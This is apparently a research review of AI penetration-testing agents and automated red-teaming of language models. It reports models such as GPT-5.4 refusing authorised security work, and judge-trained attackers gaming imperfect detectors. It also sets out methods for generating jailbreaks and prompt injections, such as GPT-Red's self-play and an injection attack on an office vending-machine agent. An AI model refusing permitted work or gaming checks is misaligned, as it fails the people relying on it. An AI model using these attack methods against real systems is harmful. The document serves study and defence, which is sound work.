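To find out whether specialists hold up, researchers would need to run the same specialists and generalists on new tasks inside and outside each specialist's domain, and measure how much the specialist's lead changes. With GPT-5, for example, Cochise took control of two of the five GOAD hosts and VulnBot took control of one, which gave Cochise a lead of 20 percentage points. Cochise trailed VulnBot by two points on XBOW and by 31 on the 13 practice machines, so its relative position worsened by 22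 and 51 points respectively. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few hosts and practice machines.

A fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning, run in the same program. A specialised framework should be compared with a plain agent that has the same backbone model and budget.

The tasks outside a specialist's domain should also vary in how far they are from it. For PrivEsc-LLM, a family of Linux weaknesses missing from its training is a small step, FreeBSD is a larger one and a web application is larger still. Researchers can test an attacker trained against AI models in the same way by giving it new attack goals. Some targets should have no known weakness, to reveal false positives, and some should have defences. He et al. report that every agent in a 2025 benchmark scored zero on tasks that required getting past a web application firewall,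 which filters suspicious requests.

It is difficult to test agents repeatedly on new tasks. Lee and colleagues' system makes live competitions practical by entering all the agents under one team account. It records what each agent has solved separately and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents don't help one another or distort the scoreboard much. But competitions are short, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Private tasks written for testing would allow more repeats, as long as nobody published the solutions.

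The test would have to be large. If success rates are near 50%, it would need roughly 200 independent attempts per system in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the specialist's lead between domains, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent, so running 20 tasks ten times each would provide less information than running 200 different tasks once each.

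Model fees need not be the main obstacle. Deng and colleagues estimate that the 10,620 runs in their second round of tests cost $2,760 in total. Writing a few hundred new tasks and keeping them out of training data would probably take far more effort.

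## Which model to put inside a framework: success, cost and refusals

Developers can still use a fine-tuned model as the backbone of a framework. Two projects, xOffense and Pen-Strategist, come close to isolating the effect of fine-tuning because they change the model and keep most of the framework fixed. Besides the success rate, a red team has to consider whether a model costs too much to run repeatedly, refuses to attack, or requires sending a client's data to another company.

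### xOffense

*xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) kept VulnBot's three phases but replaced its large general model with Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on security text that included write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines. The training examples also included machine-generated reasoning.

The fine-tuned model completed 24 of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks (72.7%), while the untuned Qwen3-32B completed 10 (30.3%). The fine-tuned model did better in every category. It completed three of the four cryptography tasks, compared with none for the untuned model, and six of the 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, compared with three.

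Both models had the same tools, sampling settings and limits on steps and time. The untuned model probably ran inside xOffense throughout, because Phung and colleagues credit the whole gain to fine-tuning and the untuned model used the framework's knowledge base in a later test. However, they label it "base", which is also their label for Llama models that ran without any framework. If the untuned model also ran without one, the 42-point gain combines the effects of the training and the framework.

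The comparison with larger models is less rigorous. VulnBot with Llama 3.1 405B also completed 10 tasks, but that figure seems to come from VulnBot's own paper, which reports the same number. The sub-task scores are not comparable, because xOffense's 79% is out of 317 sub-tasks and VulnBot's 69% is out of 210.

Phung and colleagues also tested the models on six whole practice machines, counting the best of five runs on each. Without retrieval, VulnBot running on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model, beat the fine-tuned model on two of them. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model completed every sub-task on those two machines, while the untuned model completed only a quarter of the sub-tasks on one of them. Retrieved documents had misled several of the frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested, so fine-tuning may have made this model better at using them.

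### Pen-Strategist

In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) specialised only the planner. They collected 2,165 examples from 240 practice machines, each pairing the state of a test with the next strategy from a published walkthrough. During training, Qwen3-14B proposed four strategies for each situation, GPT-4o scored how closely each one matched the walkthrough, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more probable. The reward therefore depended on GPT-4o's judgement and did not require the planner to break into a machine, although He and colleagues list the result among models trained with verifiable rewards.

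Ginige and colleagues then replaced GPT-5 with the trained model as the planner in PentestGPT, VulnBot and AutoPentester, a framework that runs its own commands. On six machines outside the training data, the share of sub-tasks completed rose in relative terms by 46.5% in PentestGPT, 52.5% in VulnBot and 43.4% in AutoPentester, an average of 47.5%. In a separate test on three of the machines, AutoPentester's average rose from 49% to 60%.

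The frameworks stayed the same, but the new planner differed from GPT-5 in its maker and size as well as its training. The result therefore shows that a small specialist can do GPT-5's job as a planner, without showing how much of the gain came from the training. A smaller experiment does separate the two. Ginige and colleagues ran PentestGPT five times on each of 20 capture-the-flag challenges, using three different planners:

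| Planner | Successful runs (of 100) | Challenges solved at least once (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-14B | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 8 |
| Trained Qwen3-14B | 17 | 11 |

The training more than tripled the number of successful runs, though the trained planner's lead over GPT-5 is small enough to be due to chance. No planner solved any of the other nine challenges in any run.

Pen-Strategist has a second, far smaller model that chooses the next type of action and the tools for it from a fixed list. Adding it to AutoPentester raised the average on the three machines from 60% to 66% and eliminated attempts to use tools that were missing or unsupported. But failures to write a working exploit rose from one to three, so the system may have reached this harder step more often because it planned better.

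Claude Code on its own completed 46% of the sub-tasks on the six machines, less than PentestGPT or AutoPentester with the trained planner, but slightly more than VulnBot.

### Five web applications and four set-ups

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, argue that security work needs models trained specially for it. Their company, SuperIntel, makes two such models, so it would benefit if they were right. They built five web applications, including a shop and a bank, with 118 known weaknesses between them, and tested four set-ups:

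- Direct prompting: the agent receives the application's address and an instruction to look for weaknesses. It has only a shell, files and web requests to work with.
- External tools: the agent also has a browser and a program that records and replays web traffic.
- Structured method: a separate agent for each family of weakness follows a professional tester's procedure, such as logging in as two users and comparing what each can see. These agents have the same external tools.
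- Fixed confirmation logic: the language model explores the target and proposes inputs, while ordinary code runs the tests and decides whether a weakness is real. This version uses no external tools.

The table adds up the results for the five applications. Claude Code was the agent in every row.

| Set-up | Weaknesses found (of 118) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17 | 14% |
| External tools | 36 | 31% |
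| Structured method | 83 | 70% |
| Fixed confirmation logic | 68 | 58% |

The abstract gives lower figures for general models, 4–8% with direct prompting and 10–19% with external tools. The upper ends match the results for the first two applications alone (4 of 53 and 10 of 53), so these ranges may predate the other three. Dahiya and colleagues also describe the gain from a structured method as fourfold, which fits the first two applications, but the gain across all five is 2.3-fold. They report detection with a structured method of over 50% for each family of weakness, though their main table groups results by application, with detection rates of 69% to 71%.

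Claude Code is a general agent, so the rise from 36 weaknesses to 83 came from the procedures that Dahiya and colleagues wrote for it, not from specialist training. They say that their own attack model finds a similar number of weaknesses with fixed confirmation logic, but they give no figures. The experiment is therefore good evidence for structured procedures but almost none for the specialist models.

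The choice of backbone still mattered. The same structured agents found 48 weaknesses with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83 with Claude Code. Gemini did better on the two smallest applications, finding 18 of their 20 weaknesses against Claude Code's 14, but on the largest it found only 10 of 45 against Claude Code's 32. Dahiya and colleagues report that in long runs Gemini lost track of the task and began to test pages at random, despite having written procedures to follow.

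The same team wrote the procedures and the applications, which may have improved the results. On the shop, the version with fixed logic found all 18 weaknesses in five classes and none of the other 14, so its score could be very different on a site with a different mix of weaknesses.

### False alarms

With Gemini, the structured agents also reported 45 weaknesses that were not on the list, so only 52% of their reports were correct. Fixed confirmation logic should reduce such errors. Dahiya and colleagues say in one place that it cannot produce false positives and in another that its false positive rate is below 20%, and they publish no count that would show which is correct.

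A separate test measured false positives more carefully. Each model had to classify 150 functions in C, Java or Python as vulnerable or safe; 78 were vulnerable and 72 were safe. Precision is the share of a model's "vulnerable" verdicts that were right.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel's defence model | 66 | 7 | 90% |
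| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 68% |

The specialist raised the fewest false alarms but missed more weaknesses than four of the general models. SuperIntel designed it to answer "safe" when in doubt, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Dahiya and colleagues did not test the open 80B model from which the specialist was trained, so the effect of the training is unknown here too.

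These precision figures are high partly because half of the functions were vulnerable. A team might instead scan 10,000 functions of which only 100 are vulnerable. At the same error rates, the defence model would find about 85 of them and raise about 960 false alarms, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find 92 and raise nearly 4,300 false alarms. With either model, the team would need an automatic way to confirm findings.

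### Cost per success

A cheap model can have a lower cost per success than a more expensive one, even if it usually fails. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts and costs *c*/*p* on average.

The table compares two hypothetical models. Its last row adds $20 to every attempt for the staff time needed to check the result and reset the target.

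| | Cheap, weak model | Expensive, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $80 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% |
| Average attempts per success | 20 | 2 |
| Cost per success | $20 | $160 |
| Cost per success with $20 of staff time per attempt | $420 | $200 |

Counting only model fees, the weak model costs one-eighth as much as the strong one. Once staff time costs more than about $8 per attempt, the strong model is cheaper overall. Weak models are therefore most economical where a program can check for success and restore the target, as in a capture-the-flag challenge.

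AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. A separate comparison of cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 $12.50.

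Training and structure can both lower the cost per success, as training did for PrivEsc-LLM. Dahiya and colleagues put their version with fixed logic at $3 to $5 per application, compared with $15 to $30 for general models. Based on the totals above, that is roughly 22 to 37 cents per weakness found, compared with $2 to $4 if the higher price applies to Claude Code with external tools.

### When retries stop helping

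The formula assumes the model has the same chance of success on every target. Suppose instead that the cheap model's 5% success rate is an average, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 10% of targets and no chance on the rest. After three failures on a target, the probability that the model can solve it at all has fallen to 1.4%, so a fourth attempt has only a 0.7% chance of success. At $1 per attempt, that works out to $146 per success, slightly less than the strong model's $160. After four failures the figure rises to $290, so the team should switch to the strong model.

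The strong model would probably also do worse than usual on targets where the cheap one had failed. This would delay the switch only slightly, because the cheap model's expected cost roughly doubles with every failure. If the strong model's chance of success were 25% instead of 50%, the team should make just one extra attempt with the cheap model before switching.

In the xOffense results, retries helped less than independent attempts would have, evidently because some sub-tasks were beyond each model however often it tried. The untuned model completed 23% of sub-tasks on average over five runs. If every sub-task had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have completed 73% of them at least once, but it completed only 52%. The fine-tuned model averaged 61% and would have completed 99% at least once under the same assumptions, but it completed 79%.

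On AISI's 32-step corporate range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then made no further progress. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, a lower price per run does not help a team that needs the later steps.

### Refusals

A refused request lowers the chance of success just as a failed attack does. In tests by Dahiya and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused authorised security work in two or three of five runs. It never completed the structured method because it kept stopping partway through. Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos but gave up after repeated denials. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models.

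Frameworks can make refusals a bigger problem because they call the model so often. If a model refuses 2% of requests at random and a run makes 100 requests, the chance of no refusals is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Developers can train a model to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, built from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous specialist, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and 1.5% for Sol. Removing the filters around Sol raised its completion rate only to 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself.

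Specialist training changed the model's willingness to comply far more consistently than its skill. Because the two models share a base, OpenAI's other tests isolate the effect on skill unusually well, and the results are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding serious unknown flaws in open-source software. On a harder test of exploit development, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, though its lead narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Sol also scored higher on a test that combines finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to the specialist sometimes writing shorter reports.

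### Access for vetted testers

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic also varies its safeguards by user.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under this tier. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and red-teaming, and individuals cannot apply for it. It gives approved organisations GPT-5.6-Cyber and reduces refusals on the strongest general models, including Astra. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. A freelance tester may therefore get worse results from Astra than its published scores, which AISI measured with the safeguards off.

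Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers, Red Team Access is for organisations whose core work is attacking systems with permission, and Specialized Access is for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer.

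Neither programme lets a firm freely pass the model on to its clients. Anthropic requires a second approval for client work, which is usually run as a managed service where the client receives only reviewed results and never prompts the model. OpenAI has a partner programme for customer-facing work, whose members include NCC Group and SpecterOps. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access stays with the partner, and the safeguards can include an agreed testing scope, logging and human oversight.

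Approved users still get some refusals, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A team that designs its framework around one restricted model therefore needs a second model to switch to.

### Client data and the open-weight lag

Vetted access does not by itself keep a client's data private. Anthropic requires data retention to watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can avoid this, but only for work on their own systems. OpenAI handles requests for zero data retention separately from Daybreak.

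A team can keep a client's data in-house by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Phung and colleagues ran the xOffense model on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Ginige and colleagues say one such card is enough for Pen-Strategist's planner. The whole framework has to be local, however, because if a team replaces only the planner and leaves a hosted model to summarise tool output, the client's data still goes to an outside company.

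Open-weight models also refuse less. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task but usually complied after a few more attempts, and that safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests of open models. Developers also cannot withdraw a model that a team has already downloaded. AISI warns that attackers benefit too, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies or restore safeguards that users have removed.

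The open models that offer this independence are weaker than the leading closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short security tasks, which put it four months behind. On the cyber ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

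If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, the best open models of December 2026 would match the closed models of May to August. By that period, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could already complete the 32-step range in some attempts. But AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump those two made in April. A team that must keep its data in-house would have to test the current open models itself.

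## Specialist and general attackers when the target is an AI model

An attack on an AI model is usually just text. The attacker has no network to map and can often reset the target by starting a new conversation, so a red team can make thousands of attempts in a day. The harder tasks are deciding which attempts succeeded and finding failures that differ from one another.

The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone it should not obey. The injection is direct if the attacker writes it into the conversation, and indirect if it is in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. A program can often check whether an injection worked, for example by looking for a file the agent sent to the wrong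 address. Deciding whether an answer gives dangerous help takes judgement, and red teams usually use another model for this.

In a penetration test, one working route proves that the network is vulnerable, and the client can often close it with one repair. But developers repair an AI model by training it on examples of attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) points out that a model trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to others. Ten different failures are therefore more useful to a developer than a thousand repeats of the same one.

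### How a narrow attacker can score 90%

The attack success rate depends heavily on whether researchers count attempts or test cases. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success and the attacker makes 20 attempts per case, about 10% of attempts succeed, but about 88% of cases have at least one success.

Neither figure shows how many different weaknesses the attacker found. Suppose a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, and a fraction *q*ᵢ of those successes exploit weakness *i*. The expected number of different weaknesses found in *n* independent attempts is then the sum, over all the weaknesses, of

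1 − (1 − *p* × *q*ᵢ)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, two attackers each make 100 attempts against a model with 20 weaknesses. The narrow attacker succeeds 90% of the time, but 99% of its successes exploit the same weakness and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19. The varied attacker succeeds 30% of the time, with its successes spread evenly over all 20.

| | Narrow attacker | Varied attacker |
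|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90% | 30% |
| Expected number of weaknesses found (of 20) | 1.9 | 15.6 |
| Success rate after the developer repairs the narrow attacker's favourite | 0.9% | 28.5% |

A red team that wants to repair the model needs the varied attacker, though the narrow one may be enough if the team only wants to know how easily someone could break the model.

Researchers usually measure variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging how much the lists differ. An attacker that applies one method to many topics can therefore score as varied. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that attackers that scored well on such measures had often learned only a few tactics.

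### Separating the goal from the attack

The idea of training one language model to attack another is older than the automated penetration testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. Their methods for writing the questions ranged from simple prompting to reinforcement learning.

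Beutel and colleagues explain that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning finds something that earns the reward and then repeats it almost word for word. Prompting without training gives more varied attacks, but few of them work. Beutel and colleagues therefore have a language model first write many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The trained attacker then has to achieve whichever goal it receives, and an attack that works for one goal may earn no reward for the next.

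This varied the goals but not the tactics, so they also let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded each one for succeeding and for differing in style from the earlier ones.

### Self-play in GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies specialist training on a far larger scale. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, a general model, and trained it mainly to write prompt injections against other models that were learning to resist them.

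Each round begins with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or editing code. The training program picks a defender model, a place in the task where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender through a tool, and revises it based on the response. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the program discards the trial runs and resumes the defender's task with the final attack in place.

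GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal and follows the rules. An attack breaks the rules if, for instance, it changes something that a real outsider could not reach. Language models and ordinary code check for violations. The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. Reinforcement learning updates both models after each round.

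An attacker trained against a fixed defender would soon learn little more, since reward training stalls once every attempt succeeds. In self-play, the defender learns to resist each kind of attack, so the attacker has to find another. In smaller experiments with other models, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip repeatedly as this happened. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against others.

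Even self-play produced narrow attackers when there was only one defender, so Wallace and colleagues used many, each resistant to different kinds of attack. In one experiment, they trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. This is good evidence that the attacks were varied, but it does not show how GPT-Red compares with human testers or an untrained model on the same measure.

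All this took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run devoted to safety, and few other organisations could afford to repeat it.

### Unseen scenarios and unseen goals

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of a 2025 public competition in which people had tried to make AI agents obey hidden instructions. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026).

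Training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5 without specialist training did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red outperformed it with the same number of tests. Because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, this comparison nearly isolates the effect of specialist training, which few of the penetration-testing studies did. Some of the gain may come from greater willingness to attack, which was the clearest effect of OpenAI's specialist training for cybersecurity.

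The two models also attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that were not part of the training, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that training matters most against targets a general model cannot already break.

GPT-Red has also succeeded against a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated version, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

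In the competition, the organisers had already decided what the agents were doing and where the attacker could interfere. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would not find. It can still find some new classes. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one simulated agent to another (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

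Nearly all the published tests of GPT-Red are against OpenAI's own models, so they provide little evidence of how well it would attack Claude or Gemini. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images and attacks that span a long conversation.

A much smaller specialist had more trouble with new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write an attack for any goal described in ordinary language. A larger model supplied examples of each goal, general ways to disguise a request and a marking guide, which a judging model used to decide whether each attack had worked. The team took the goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks models for known weaknesses, and withheld some from training.

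| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals seen in training | 33.9% | 85% | 51 points |
| Goals absent from training | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 points |

The training carried over to new goals, but the gain was only a sixth as large. PrivEsc-LLM, the specialist in Linux privilege escalation, likewise did badly on the one family of weaknesses that its developers had withheld from its training. The comparison within each row is fair, but the two rows are not strictly comparable, because a judging model scored the familiar goals and garak's own detectors, mostly simple programs, scored the new ones.

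Another version of the model, trained by attacking a different model, reached 37.8% on the new goals, twice the main version's gain. But Padmakumar and colleagues had chosen their main version by its results on familiar goals, and a team facing new goals would not have known to prefer the other. Longer training did not solve the problem either. Success on some of the new goals peaked early, which suggests that the model later overfitted to the goals it was trained on.

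GPT-Red's advantages probably explain much of the difference. It started from a far stronger model and could revise an attack after seeing the target's response, whereas the 8B model wrote each attack without feedback. The new scenarios also still called for prompt injections, GPT-Red's speciality, while garak has many kinds of goals. Both versions of Qwen3-8B scored zero on some of garak's goals because the larger model's descriptions had changed those goals so much that the attacks no longer matched what the detector was designed to find.

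### Revising the strategy instead of the weights

A general agent can also improve at attacking models without any training. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent edits a single program, which determines how another model writes attacks, how often it uses each technique and which targets receive the attacks. A scorer that the agent cannot edit runs the program for five minutes and returns a score with a detailed breakdown. The agent then forms a hypothesis about what helped or hurt and makes another edit, which it keeps only if the score rises.

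The score combines success with variety:

score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (variety + novelty + coverage of harm categories + coverage of targets)

Every term runs from 0 to 1. The weights still favour a narrow attacker. At full coverage, a strategy with 90% success and no variety or novelty scores 0.74, while one with 60% success and 0.8 for both variety and novelty scores 0.72.

Gautam and colleagues ran the search once against four moderately protected models (the "Standard" run) and once against two better-protected ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini (the "Frontier" run). Three techniques produced 90% of the successes in the Standard run, and two produced 97% in the Frontier run. The attacks covered all eight categories of harm, so the topics varied far more than the methods.

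They then turned each run into a fixed set of 200 prompts and sent it to five models that neither search had used. For comparison, they also sent eight existing prompt sets, and the table shows the two strongest. The figures are attack success rates.

| Target | JBDistill-Bench | WildJailbreak | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
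| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 33.4% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6% | 11.8% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The main result is that the Standard set's average is 17.0 points above that of the best existing set. Much of that lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of GPT-4.1, which the search had used as a target. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, which halves the lead to 8.5 points. On Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, one of the existing sets did better than the Standard set.

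The Frontier set transferred more widely. Its success rate averaged 33.8% with GPT-4.1-mini excluded, and its results on four of the five models were nearly equal. Gautam and colleagues think better-protected targets forced the agent to give up shortcuts that work on only one family of models. Even so, the Frontier set succeeded only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2.

The rival prompt sets were all fixed, so the methods behind them could not adapt to the new targets. The experiment therefore shows that the agent's search produced better prompts than those in existing collections, which is a weaker result than beating a trained attacker that adapts to its target.

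A further experiment tested how much freedom the agent needs. With GPT-4.1 as the target, one version could only adjust numerical settings, another could also add techniques to a library, and the full version could rewrite the whole program. Their average success rates over the last 13 of 30 rounds were 46%, 64% and 79%. The best single rounds of the library and full versions were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so full freedom mainly helped the agent keep its success rate high. The library version kept losing novelty because each technique it added seemed novel for only a round or two.

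A team can train a small model to direct an attacker instead of training the attacker itself. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a large public collection of harmful requests and ways to disguise them, which offers over eight trillion combinations of one request and two disguises. A network with only a few thousand weights learns which combinations are promising, and a language model without further training writes the attacks.

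Against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded in 8.8% of 10,000 attempts. The network raised this to 15.5% when set to favour exploring new combinations and to 45.0% when set to favour exploiting what had already worked. The better setting depends on whether the team wants many successes or a wide search. However, a rule against reusing a successful combination prevents the most obvious kind of repetition.

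### Choosing tests from a library

Another way to avoid training is to let an agent assemble tests from existing methods. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent with a library of more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 ways to score the result. A tester states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the methods, runs them and writes up the findings. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, whose platform the agent runs on, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

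Their case study used three of the attack methods and a few of the transformations on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The agent ran 674 attacks for 68 goals in about three hours, without any new code. They report an attack success rate of about 85%.

The 85% figure corresponds to the 573 attacks that the platform recorded as "findings". The platform also classified the attacks by outcome, and it counted only 401 (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks make up 421 of the findings, which leaves 152, the same number that the platform rated as low severity. The 85% therefore appears to include 152 attacks that Llama Scout refused, so a red team would do better to quote 59.5%.

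The rates for the separate attack methods, 96% to 100%, cannot be averages of the same kind either, because the overall rate would then be at least 96%. They may be the share of goals that each method achieved at least once.

Llama Scout was also an easy target. Dheekonda and colleagues report 80% success when the agent applied no transformation at all, so the case study reveals little about how well the agent chooses. They acknowledge that they did not compare its choices with an expert's. They also offer no controlled comparison to support the claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours, though an agent that writes the code plausibly saves a tester a great deal of time.

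### When the judge is wrong

Gautam and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges, and counted an attack as successful if at least two agreed. They checked the judges against human verdicts on 1,100 responses. With a marking guide taken from earlier research, only 66.5% of the responses the judges called harmful were harmful, because the judges confused discussing a dangerous topic with giving dangerous help. A new guide raised this precision to 91.3%, while the share of harmful responses that the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

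Such errors matter most when the target is well defended. Let *s* be the true success rate, *r* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes:

measured rate = *r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

If *r* is 95% and *f* is 10%, a true rate of 50% appears as 52.5%, a harmless error, but a true rate of 5% appears as about 14%, and two-thirds of the reported successes are false. In practice, *f* depends on the kind of response. Judges seldom mistake a flat refusal for help, which is why several of the existing prompt sets could score exactly zero on GPT-5.2. They more often misjudge long answers that discuss a topic without giving useful help.

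An attacker that learns from a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained a model on a single goal with one of garak's detectors as the reward, it tended to write simpler attacks and more often satisfied the detector without achieving the goal. They saw little of this when they trained on many goals, each with its own marking guide. The risk remains when an attacker searches without training. AutoRISE keeps whatever its three judges reward, and the same judges score the final prompts, so any error they share can carry over from the search into the results.

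Dreadnode's case study is less protected against judging errors, since a single model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged them. The platform lets a person correct the verdicts and then recalculates the rates. Checking the verdicts this way would be worth doing before anyone acts on the findings.

GPT-Red depends less on a judge's opinion for prompt injection, its main speciality, because a program can check the outcome of many injections, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for penetration testing. For jailbreaks, it relies on marking guides in training, as the others do. Mistakes still occur in its evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, one appeared to succeed, but a person who inspected it found the scoring was wrong.

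### Costs and repeated use

AutoRISE's two runs took about 15 hours and cost $116 in model fees, more than half of which went to the judges. The Standard run found 579 successful attacks at about 7 cents each, and the Frontier run found 258 at about 29 cents each. Trying a finished set on another model costs $1 to $3. All of these costs are far lower than the cost of training GPT-Red.

Reusing old attacks has limits, though. Every prompt in the Frontier set had worked at least once on GPT-5.4 or o4-mini, yet the whole set later succeeded only 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. This is partly because models answer the same prompt differently each time, so a search that keeps every success also keeps some prompts that worked by chance. A developer can also train the next model on a published set.

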